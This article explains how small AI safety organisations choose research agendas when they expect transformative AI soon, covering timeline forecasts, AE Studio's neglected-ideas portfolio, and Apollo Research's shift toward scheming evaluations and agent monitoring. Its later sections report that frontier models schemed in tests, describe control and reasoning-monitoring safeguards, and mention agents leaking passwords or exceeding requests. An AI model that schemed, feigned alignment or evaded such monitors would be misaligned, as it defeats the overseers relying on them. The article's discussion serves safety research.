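# How small AI safety organisations choose neglected research when they expect transformative AI within a few years

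## The decision and the forecasts behind it

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. The companies that build the most advanced systems employ their own safety researchers, and small independent organisations, some of them charities and others businesses, also work in the field. A small organisation can pursue only a few lines of research at a time, and its choice depends heavily on how soon its members expect AI to transform the world.

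A team of fifteen researchers with enough money for one serious project could spend two years building tests that catch a language model deceiving its users. Or it could spend ten years on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. Plenty of other groups already build tests for deception. Hardly anyone works on agent foundations, and if the research succeeded, it might show how to design a system that is safe from the start. The team could reasonably choose either project if transformative AI is twenty years away, but if it is four years away, the theory would be finished six years too late.

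Each of these projects belongs to an agenda, a line of research with a stated goal and an account of how it would reduce risk. "The AI that matters" here is transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord offers some rough markers for it: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because the upheaval would probably disrupt any plan meant to produce results afterwards. A person's or group's timelines are their probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives, although people often quote a single year in conversation. "Short" timelines here put the arrival within about five years.

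### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders and career advisers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and labour to where they do the most good, commonly compare problems by three factors. Importance is how much good would come of solving the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem receives relative to its importance, and it matters because fifteen more people change a field of fifteen far more than a field of two hundred. Multiplied together, the factors give a rough value for joining in:

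value of the team's work = good from solving the whole problem × share solved by doubling the effort × (size of the team ÷ number already working on it)

With invented figures, the fifteen researchers' choice might look like this.

| | Deception tests | Agent theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of catastrophe if wholly solved | 2 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Share of the problem solved by doubling the effort | 10% | 10% |
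| Researchers already at work | 200 | 15 |
| Value of fifteen more | 0.015 points | 0.10 points |
| Years until the work pays off | 2 | 10 |

The theory is half as important as the tests but comes out almost seven times as valuable, solely because so few people work on it. This calculation leaves out the last row of the table. If transformative AI arrives in year five, the tests are worth 0.015 points and the theory is worth nothing. To rank the two projects, the team needs to multiply each value by the chance that the project finishes in time. On these figures, the theory is worth more only if the chance of having ten years is more than about 15% of the chance of having two.

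### What a small organisation cannot do

A large laboratory risks less on a long project than a small organisation does. A company with a thousand researchers can assign fifteen of them to a theory that will take ten years to develop and lose little if transformative AI arrives in year five, because the others were working on something else. A fifteen-person organisation would have to commit its entire staff to the same project.

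Small groups also have too little computing power to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, so they test their ideas on smaller models or through whatever access a developer sells or grants them. Their money tends to come from a few foundations and wealthy donors, whose forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive matter as much as the team's own. A ten-year project needs a funder who still believes in it years after it starts.

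A small organisation can invent a better test or a safer design, but it cannot make frontier developers adopt it. Even a well-connected outside group works on the developers' terms. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers into the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic kept the right to censor non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Each company also decides whether to give such a group access at all, as a reporter noted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A project that depends on developers using its results therefore carries a risk that the three factors leave out, and it needs time for persuasion as well as research.

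### Where the forecasts stood in November 2026

METR's visit to Anthropic also changed the forecasts. In its 5 November report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. According to Infobae, METR warned that its index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It also said the estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research.

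Five days later the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, brought its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep the best human team in the world without AI. That is close to full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do all AI research and development without people. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Lifland's previous median for the superhuman researcher was around 2030.

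The group estimated its new dates in several ways. A straight-line extension of the recent rate of improvement in "research taste", the skill of picking good ideas and experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that AI company staff report for themselves gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027. The group's full model, restricted to the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The agreement between these estimates is weaker support than it would be if they didn't draw heavily on evidence from one company, much of it not public. METR treated informal staff estimates of speed-ups as very weak evidence. Lifland and colleagues say that they published in a hurry and that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the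 main conclusion.

The forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a team that thinks governments or companies might do so should expect later dates. The forecasts also use different milestones. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A company could reach that point and still need people to decide what to research. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, had just moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

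Outside the group, opinion is more divided. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". An essay on timelines in the newsletter Multiplier, whose author defers to Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research, uses a 50% chance of full automation by March 2031. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI, expects much slower progress, and Forethought gives his median for the full automation of remote work as 2045. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the average expected wait for artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) shrank from about fifty years to about five within half a decade, though the distribution is still very broad. Surveys of thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 asked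 when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers came about 30% sooner in the second survey, but the middle 80% of the probability still ran from years to centuries. Erdil's estimate and the surveys predate METR's November report.

### The task-length trend

Much of the argument about when transformative AI will arrive is based on one measurement, METR's time horizon. METR gives AI models a large set of tasks that people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a chosen reliability, usually 50% or 80%. On METR's original chart, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every four months.

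METR updated the measurement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage in The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow about a hundredfold in two years, from one working week to about two working years. By the time the fifteen researchers finished their shorter project, an AI system might be able to do a task as long as that project.

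That extrapolation may well be wrong, because developers have improved their models fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Both findings appear in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a research direction is more like these two tasks than like coding, and it is a large part of what a safety organisation does.

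The horizon also varies greatly with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is about twenty times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's earlier set, and two or three times shorter on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and argues that forecasters badly overestimate the length of real research task that AI can handle. He finds that the horizon at 80% reliability on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's chart would predict.

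Even with perfect measurements, nobody would know how long a horizon has to be before a company could do without its engineers. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and added that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. It now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. The trend in horizons is good evidence that AI is improving quickly at checkable work, but much weaker evidence about when a ten-year theory project would become pointless.

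### How wide one forecast can be

Kokotajlo is among the best-known advocates of short timelines, but even his forecast, which Ord reproduced earlier in 2026, was spread over decades. The forecast was for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

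Forethought also divides the distribution by American presidential terms, giving 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. Suppose the fifteen researchers start in January 2027. The two-year project would end with the current term and have a 72% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. The ten-year project would end with the third term and have a 24% chance. On the invented figures in the table, the ten-year project, the theory, would still be the better choice, at 0.024 points against 0.011. That result is unreliable because it depends on guesses about tractability that no one can check, but it does show that a slow project can't be ruled out only because AI will probably come first.

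A single forecast year is also a poor guide to more ordinary decisions. Multiplier considers someone who could start a policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree that would make each later year of work 40% more effective. If transformative AI arrives exactly at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect. If the probability of arrival is spread over a range of dates, the degree comes out slightly ahead. Ord, whose median for transformative AI is 2038, concludes more generally that people should plan for the whole distribution.

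Timeline forecasts will change during a project. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. They then considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that progress was running at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. By November, it thought AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. A team that had dropped a ten-year theory project whenever forecasts shortened, and resumed it whenever they lengthened, would have finished nothing. Mowshowitz advises distrusting any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, as well as any plan that fails if the crucial events come later.

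Small organisations that expect transformative AI within a few years have settled on five main approaches. Some try many neglected ideas at once, hoping that a few prove important. Others take on only work that developers or governments could use within two or three years. A third group starts slow research now and counts on AI systems to finish it. A fourth leaves technical research altogether and tries to slow AI down through policy. A fifth keeps its slow research programmes going because transformative AI may come late enough for them to matter.

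## Trying many neglected ideas at once

AE Studio, a software and data science consultancy in Los Angeles, spends its profits on alignment research. It originally planned to help develop brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which pass information directly between a brain and a computer, in the hope that people who used them would become capable enough to solve alignment. Then OpenAI released GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in quick succession. AE Studio writes that it began to expect transformative AI sooner, and that BCIs no longer seemed likely to develop quickly enough to help. In 2023 the company published a new agenda to try many alignment ideas that other researchers had overlooked.

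AE Studio thought that alignment researchers had explored only a small part of the space of plausible ideas, and that the dominant agendas might have settled on local maxima. Researchers who improve one method a little at a time can end up with the best version of a method that was never going to be good enough. A group that starts with a very different method has a chance of finding something better. AE Studio still makes this argument, and adds that the field's talent and funding are concentrated on a handful of agendas.

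Shorter timelines strengthen the argument, because a field that tries one agenda after another may run out of time. Judd Rosenblatt, the company's chief executive, made this point in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (2025). He called for researchers to test many unusual ideas in parallel and expected the vast majority to fail.

### The ten ideas

AE Studio set three tests for an idea. An idea had to have a reasonable chance of contributing to a good outcome, meaning that superintelligent AI at least does not destroy humanity and ideally leaves people with more control over their lives. Other researchers must not have already explored it satisfactorily. AE Studio's staff, who knew neuroscience, data science and machine learning, also had to be able to contribute to it.

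Ten ideas passed. Three of them need BCIs: mapping human values from brain activity, training AI systems on brain signals, and using advanced AI to develop better BCIs that would make alignment researchers more capable. Two draw on neuroscience without needing new hardware. One is to copy the brain's mechanisms for caring about others, and the other is to bring neuroscientists together with specialists in mechanistic interpretability, who study how a neural network computes its answers. AE Studio also hoped to scale up "provably safe" architectures, AI designs that engineers could mathematically prove safe, though it admitted that these were probably the least neglected of the ten. The other four concern people and money: recruiting talented people from overlooked fields, helping founders start safety-focused businesses, putting consultancy staff to work on alignment and spreading that arrangement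 to other firms, and lobbying governments to fund alignment research.

The case for copying the brain is that humans already show how an intelligent agent can come to care about others. AE Studio proposed to work out how the brain produces empathy, self-control and theory of mind (the ability to tell what others believe and want), and to build similar mechanisms into AI. Its main example is self-other overlap, in which researchers give a model matched prompts, some about itself and some about someone else, and measure how much its internal activity differs between them. They then add a term to the training objective that reduces this difference. A model that represents other people much as it represents itself may be less able to deceive them. The method assumes little about a model's architecture, so it might also work on future systems. The analogy is limited, however, because people have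 all of these mechanisms and still deceive one another.

Reinforcement learning from neural feedback would train a model using people's brain activity as well as their ratings. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. AE Studio suggested adding brain activity because it may carry information about what people want that their ratings leave out. The company accepted that the improvement in the signal would have to justify the cost of recording brain activity.

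Santaniello, Russell and colleagues at Tufts University have since tried a simple version in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025). They gave 25 volunteers a headband that uses infrared light to measure blood flow in the front of the brain. The volunteers watched or controlled a simulated robot arm and two simple video games, and a classifier used a few seconds of brain data to predict whether the performance was good or bad. Its average F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 67%. Random guessing between two equally common outcomes would score about 50%. When the classifier had to distinguish three levels of performance, the score fell to 46%.

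The next step was to use such signals in training. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used brain recordings from 21 people to help a simulated robot arm learn to pick up a cube and put it down elsewhere. The arm learned faster when the brain signal was used to adjust the software's estimate of how good each action was. Adding the signal to the reward, which is closest to AE Studio's proposal, made little or no difference. They also caution that their labels recorded how close each action was to the best one, which may not match what the volunteer thought of it. A computer can calculate such labels without a brain scan, so the experiment doesn't show whether brain signals reveal preferences that people fail to express, which is the reason to use them in alignment.

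Lobbying for research money differs from the other nine ideas because success would fund many of them, as well as other people's ideas. In 2023 AE Studio reported that members of Congress and their staff were taking alignment more seriously than many people had expected. It advised alignment organisations to prepare for perhaps ten to a thousand times as much money, and warned that a naive campaign could badly damage AI safety policy. By 2025 Rosenblatt was proposing a programme modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. He also wanted the government to offer computing credits or preferential contracts to firms that adopt the best alignment methods, and to reserve some of the computing power on federal land for alignment research. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal article *How Trump can make AI safe*, he called for a "Manhattan Project-style initiative" to fund several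 unconventional lines of research at once.

### The arithmetic of many bets

AE Studio supported its approach with a short calculation. Suppose there are n unexplored ideas, and each has the same small probability p of being crucial to progress in alignment. The chance that any one idea is not crucial is 1 − p. If the ideas are independent, the chance that none of them is crucial is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. In every other case at least one idea is crucial, so:

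chance that at least one idea is crucial = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 100 ideas each have an independent 1% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). With 1,000 ideas, it is above 99%. AE Studio concluded that it made sense to take "many shots on goal".

The mathematics is correct, but 63% is the chance that the hundred ideas include a crucial one. An organisation has that chance of trying a crucial idea only if it tries all hundred, and AE Studio is much too small to do that. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an outside description of the agenda, estimates that it has 15 full-time staff. The AI Alignment Foundation, a non-profit that AE Studio founded, lists four active lines of research.

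This example applies AE Studio's formula to a team that can try five ideas at a time, but the calculations are not AE Studio's. If we assume that each idea has a 1% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one of the five is crucial is 4.9%. The team would need to try 69 ideas, or about fourteen rounds of five, to have an even chance of trying a crucial one. If each round took a year, a team that expected transformative AI within five years would have time for about five of the fourteen rounds.

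AE Studio said it assumed only for simplicity that its ideas would succeed or fail independently, and the assumption is optimistic. Slow progress in BCI hardware would make three of its ten ideas fail together, and the company had already concluded that the hardware would probably come too late. Many more could fail if no method developed on today's models works on far more capable ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a flaw like this makes all the ideas worthless, and that otherwise each idea has a 2% chance of being crucial. The average chance per idea is still 1%, but the chance that at least one is crucial is lower than if the ideas were independent.

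| Ideas tried | Independent, 1% each | 50% chance that all are worthless, otherwise 2% each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The shared flaw hardly affects the small team, which was unlikely to succeed anyway. It matters far more to a government or foundation that backs hundreds of ideas, because adding more ideas cannot raise its chance of success above 50%.

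Little research addresses how far alignment methods share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or a model that learns early in training to feign good behaviour. Three techniques that developers can easily add to current systems, including RLHF, could all fail under the same five conditions. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalises badly from its alignment training. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. It relies on theoretical judgement rather than experiments, and it covers established proposals rather than untried ideas.

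Their conclusion does support part of AE Studio's case. If the common methods would all fail in the same circumstances, a less reliable method that fails in different ones may be worth more than another common method. But a funder who accepted this would choose ideas for how they differ from existing methods, and a neglected idea may fail in the same circumstances as those methods.

### From a crucial idea to a safer system

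Trying a crucial idea only helps if the team recognises it and finishes the work before transformative AI arrives, and developers adopt the result in time. If each of these three steps has a 50% chance once the previous one has succeeded, the small team's 4.9% chance of trying a crucial idea becomes about a 0.6% chance of getting one adopted in time. For a funder backing 100 ideas that may share a flaw, the chance falls from 43% to about 5%.

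AE Studio tries to improve these odds by providing researchers with engineers, research managers and computing power so that they can quickly find out which ideas work. It also helps to run a fellowship, which *AIAF Fellowship 2026* describes as eight weeks of full-time, paid research, mainly on neglected approaches. A team that started a new idea every eight weeks would try about a dozen in two years, which raises the chance of trying a crucial one to about 11%. Eight weeks may be long enough to show that an idea fails on a small model, but it is much less likely to show that an idea would work in a frontier system. Faster testing may therefore make a crucial idea easier to miss.

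AI systems may soon let small teams try far more ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one a known failure to reduce, such as deception. Each searched the literature, proposed a training method and tested it on a model for about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods outperformed those that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. No such benchmark exists for an idea like mapping human values from brain activity, and someone would still have to judge which of several hundred results mattered.

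Developers often regard safety as a tax, an expense or a loss of performance that puts them behind their competitors. To make adoption more likely, AE Studio looks for methods with a negative tax, which make a model both safer and more capable. Rosenblatt gives RLHF as an example. Researchers devised it as an alignment technique, and the leading companies adopted it largely because it made their models more useful. If AE Studio could repeat that, it would need to do much less persuading. But the requirement rules out any idea that would make AI safer but reduce its performance, and Dung and Mai found the fewest weaknesses in two of the techniques with the highest tax among those they examined.

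After all these adjustments, the formula supports a diverse field much better than it supports any one small team, because a field can try many more ideas. The Alignment Project, a fund that the British government's AI Security Institute created, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to the institute. OpenAI has given the fund $7.5 million, saying that it wants to support independent research and conceptual approaches outside the frontier companies. If each of 60 projects independently had a 1% chance of being crucial, there would be a 45% chance that at least one was. With the possible shared flaw, the figure is 35%. Not all of the fund's projects pursue neglected ideas, but the example shows the scale at which breadth starts to help.

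A small team may still have good reason to contribute its five ideas. Suppose a crucial idea would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. The team's 0.6% chance of delivering one would then be worth 0.06 points, four times as much as the fifteen researchers' deception tests under the invented figures used earlier. That comparison depends almost entirely on p, the chance that an idea is crucial, which nobody has measured. If p were 0.1% instead of 1%, the five ideas would be worth about 0.006 points, less than half as much as the tests.

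For a team of this size, choosing well matters more than trying many ideas. Five ideas that each have a 3% chance of being crucial give a 14% chance that at least one is, the same as fifteen ideas with a 1% chance each. AE Studio's third test, whether its staff have relevant skills, is one way to choose. The company has also changed its choices since 2023, when its list of ten ideas did not include its modular training method, which keeps dangerous knowledge in removable parts of a model. AE Studio (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive has since cited the method as promising. The 2023 list is therefore a poor measure of what the team might find.

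### Ideas that could do harm

The calculation leaves out any harm a failed idea could do. Roman Leventov objected to this in *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a response to the 2023 agenda. He thought AE Studio was using a version of the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, and argued that the framework should also include the risk that progress on an agenda would make matters worse. He cited risk writer Nassim Taleb's rule that anyone who makes many bets must also limit how much each one can lose.

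Leventov was especially worried about neural feedback, which he called "a direct invitation for wireheading". A system wireheads when it gets its reward by manipulating the source of the signal instead of doing the task. Here the source would be a person's brain, so the system might learn to produce the brain activity it is rewarded for, regardless of the effect on that person. He thought expanding the use of brain-computer interfaces in any form risked a dystopia, and pointed to earlier warnings that interpretability research could also do harm.

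Trying more ideas increases this risk just as it increases the chance of success. If each idea had a 0.5% chance of causing serious damage, the chance that at least one did would be 2.5% for five ideas and 39% for 100. A team can lower these figures by abandoning an idea as soon as it looks dangerous. That works well for a device that never leaves the laboratory, but less well for a published method that other people can develop further.

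Someone replying to Leventov quantified the problem using the default settings of a model from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares the cost-effectiveness of charitable projects. In the model, a generic, very large AI safety project has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 30% chance that the effect is harmful, and the harm is 30% as large as the benefit would have been. The expected effect is positive, because benefits are more likely than harms, and larger. But it turned negative under almost every weighting the model offers for risk-averse people. The settings are placeholders that users can change, so they aren't evidence of how often safety research backfires, but the result shows that a funder's attitude to risk can change whether the same project seems worth funding.

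AE Studio had acknowledged some of these dangers in the agenda itself, writing that BCIs could make malicious people more capable too and that AI systems might learn from brain data how to manipulate their users. It accepted that an idea is not viable if nobody can find a way to avoid such harms. In its reply to Leventov, the company agreed that a model could use richer brain signals to trick the person evaluating it, but argued that existing feedback methods have this problem to a lesser extent and that every future method will have to deal with it.

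AE Studio replied that large companies would build brain-computer interfaces anyway, under pressure for short-term profit, while it could be careful because its revenue came from elsewhere. A commenter objected that most of the danger lies in how the wider economy and society use the technology, which no single manufacturer controls. AE Studio agreed that the social effects go beyond any one company, but said that a company with a humane mission is more likely to design with them in mind. This argument depends on AE Studio's influence on the industry, because its good intentions don't reduce the risk if it helps the technology advance without changing how others use it.

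AE Studio also considered whether its research might accidentally speed up AI. It argued that its contribution would be negligible because other organisations were already advancing AI so aggressively. That argument is harder to sustain for the methods with a negative tax that it is looking for. Developers will adopt such a method for its performance only if the improvement is large enough to matter to them, and an improvement that matters to several leading developers could bring transformative AI closer. The effect might still be small compared with everything else those companies do, but AE Studio would need to show this for each method.

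## Choosing work that can be used within two or three years

A small team that expects transformative AI soon may prefer work that developers or governments could use within two or three years to ideas that will probably fail. Examples include tests that detect when a model deceives its users and software that monitors AI agents. Most of this work improves existing tools, so the team is more likely to finish something useful. But more people already do it, so anyone who recommends it has to explain why the team should join them.

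### Why early arrival might deserve most of the effort

In March 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to Toby Ord's essay on planning for a wide range of possible dates for transformative AI. He accepted that forecasts should be wide but thought that most people should still focus on short timelines. He put the chance of full automation of AI research at roughly 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He added that giving full weight to other experts would move his median somewhat later, but he didn't think it made much difference.

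On those odds alone, the fifteen researchers should still choose the theory. If the 25% chance of full automation is spread evenly over two and a half years, the two-year project on tests has an 80% chance of finishing first. Greenblatt gave no figure for ten years, so suppose the ten-year project on theory has a 30% chance. With the invented values used earlier, the tests would be worth 0.012 points and the theory 0.03.

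Greenblatt's conclusion therefore depends on leverage, the expected effect of a given effort if transformative AI arrives at a given time. The tests would be ready by year two and the theory by year ten. In this example, AI has a 50% chance of arriving between those dates, when only the tests could help. The two projects would tie if effort did about 3.4 times as much good when AI arrived in that period as when it arrived later.

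He has several reasons to expect higher leverage if AI comes soon. The problem is more neglected now than it will be later, and a team can aim its work better at the near future because less will have changed by then. He thinks an early arrival would be more dangerous, and that most efforts to reduce risk do more good when the risk is high. He also expects people to avoid some biases when they plan for something close and concrete. He does not quantify any of these advantages, and he says the point about danger depends on his own views of the risks and the best ways to reduce them.

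Greenblatt also expects work for short timelines to stay useful if transformative AI arrives later, and thinks work for long timelines tends to be less useful if it arrives early. For example, a test for deception finished in 2028 might still help in 2035, but a theory due in 2037 would be too late if transformative AI arrived in 2030. This is the most persuasive part of his case, because it holds even if his probabilities are too high. The argument is weaker if AI changes so much that the team has to replace its tests.

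The counterargument he took most seriously was that work to improve the long-term future, beyond preventing a catastrophe, may have more leverage if AI comes later. He did not agree, but called himself very uncertain. Someone else doubted that planning for early arrival does little harm, because companies such as Anthropic seem to justify building frontier AI on the grounds that it is coming soon anyway. That is a serious objection to a frontier developer's strategy, but it applies much less to a fifteen-person organisation that tests other companies' models.

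### A plan for a company that will not wait

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to work out which projects to favour if timelines are short. He imagined a company that expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. His own median forecast for when AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company was 2027. Almost two years later, the AI Futures Project arrived at a similar date.

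Hobbhahn assumed there would be no major breakthroughs in alignment and no major new laws, so the company would have to rely on better versions of the tools it already had. He thought it needed to do at least two things. The first was to keep its model weights secure, because anyone who copies these learned numbers has the model. The second was to make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research, perhaps tenfold, wasn't successfully scheming, which means hiding its real aims while pursuing them. If the company could trust that AI, it could use it to work out how to make the next one safe.

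His top priorities were measures that a company could start at once:

- keeping the model's written reasoning readable and true to its actual reasons
- monitoring that reasoning and the model's actions
- "control", meaning safeguards that limit the damage even if the model is scheming
- studying when and why models scheme
- building better evaluations, or tests of what models can and tend to do
- improving computer and physical security

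To keep the reasoning readable, he wanted companies to accept up to double the cost in normal uses and five times the cost where the stakes are high. He admitted that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay this.

He gave lower priority to basic research on interpretability and on ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. He wanted this research to continue, but wrote that "figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky of a bet". He gave the same lower priority to better alignment training, more openness about safety plans and a stronger safety culture.

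Much of the list is beyond a small outside organisation, which cannot secure a developer's computers or change its culture. It can build evaluations, study scheming and design monitors for the developer to adopt. Hobbhahn called the plan a rough sketch. He had layered the measures without evidence that they fail in different circumstances, and he wanted experiments to test whether they do. Shared flaws could therefore defeat several layers of the plan at once, just as they limit a portfolio of untried ideas.

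One reader pointed out that Hobbhahn had assumed governments would not react in time, and so had left out much of the work that might make them react, such as briefing senior officials and preparing for emergencies. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see someone write that plan. Another reader objected to his claim that catastrophe was very likely if a company skipped any of the top priorities. Hobbhahn conceded that it was more accurate to say the risk would exceed what humanity should accept. His list is a reasonable guide to work that could help soon, but he did not show that each item is essential.

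### How Apollo Research changed

Apollo Research had chosen its subject before Hobbhahn wrote the plan. When it launched in 2023, it argued that many catastrophic scenarios depend on a model that appears aligned but is not, and that detecting such deception was the most important and tractable step. It divided its technical work between interpretability and behavioural tests. It expected the combination to give stronger assurance than behavioural tests alone, because a model may have hidden reasons for behaving well in a test.

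The behavioural tests produced results that developers could use quickly. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports that the group tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release and found that several frontier models could scheme in pursuit of a goal they had been given. Until about November 2024, Apollo had mostly built tests to support the argument that a model is safe because it cannot scheme. The results meant that developers could no longer generally rely on this argument, so Apollo advised them to monitor the reasoning of their most capable models. It then began designing tests of how much harm a scheming model could do, and planned to work on control from mid-2025.

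Apollo still intended to expand its interpretability work. It was developing a way to break a network's parameters into simple parts that together account for what the network does, but had tried this only on toy models. It had also tested simpler methods of detecting deception from a model's internal activity, and preliminary results suggested that these could add a layer of defence but were not reliable enough on their own. Apollo argued that the field needed a research group outside the frontier companies, whose projects most other researchers tended to follow, and was looking for a large funder to support one.

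That group did not grow at Apollo. By May 2025, Apollo Research's job advert *Evals Software Engineer* described its approach as focused on behavioural evaluations. Lee Sharkey, the co-founder who had led the interpretability team, moved to Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. His former colleague Lucius Bushnaq works there too, according to *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS. Apollo's May 2026 update describes teams for scheming, monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability.

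Apollo did not explain the change in that update or in its January 2026 announcement of a new legal structure. Short timelines may have contributed, since Hobbhahn's plan had given basic interpretability research a lower priority. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also found that researchers had many problems to solve before the field could deliver most of its practical benefits. But the departures or a lack of funding could equally explain the change, and Hobbhahn was still recommending interpretability as a field for safety businesses in 2026. The research continued at Goodfire, where Sharkey announced new work on interpreting language model parameters in May 2026.

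### From charity to company

At the end of 2024, Apollo typically had enough money for nine months, and its leaders were spending so much time raising funds that their technical work and management suffered. An organisation in that position would struggle to promise a ten-year programme, whatever it believed about when transformative AI would arrive.

In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public benefit. It said demand for its research and evaluations was growing faster than it thought a non-profit could meet. It also said the response to extreme AI risks needed to be much larger, and that a company could expand more easily. Finally, it expected AI safety to become a big market and wanted to help shape it. Apollo raised money from investors to build products in a separate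 part of the organisation, while philanthropy would continue to fund some of its research and governance work.

In *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), Hobbhahn expected that an organisation could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing power for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. He guessed that venture capitalists would provide such sums faster than charitable foundations. Customers would also supply data on real failures that a research group could not otherwise see. These are good reasons to sell products if the customers' problems resemble the ones that matter for transformative AI.

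Apollo's first product, Watcher, monitors coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. It can block an agent's action or steer it back to its task, and it keeps a record for later analysis. Security teams use it to catch immediate problems, such as an agent that leaks a password or does more than its user asked. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that the monitoring team also wants to detect scheming and attempts to avoid oversight, and will publish what it learns so that frontier developers can improve their own monitors. Apollo says that many organisations now use Watcher. That is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that Watcher would catch a scheming model.

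### Whether developers would do it anyway

The more useful a tool is to developers, the more reason they have to build it themselves. Google DeepMind already has a large safety programme. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 authors, all of whom worked there at the time, twice as many as the fifteen researchers in the example. DeepMind's interpretability team has also turned towards nearer-term work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda explained that his team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to methods it could test on current models.

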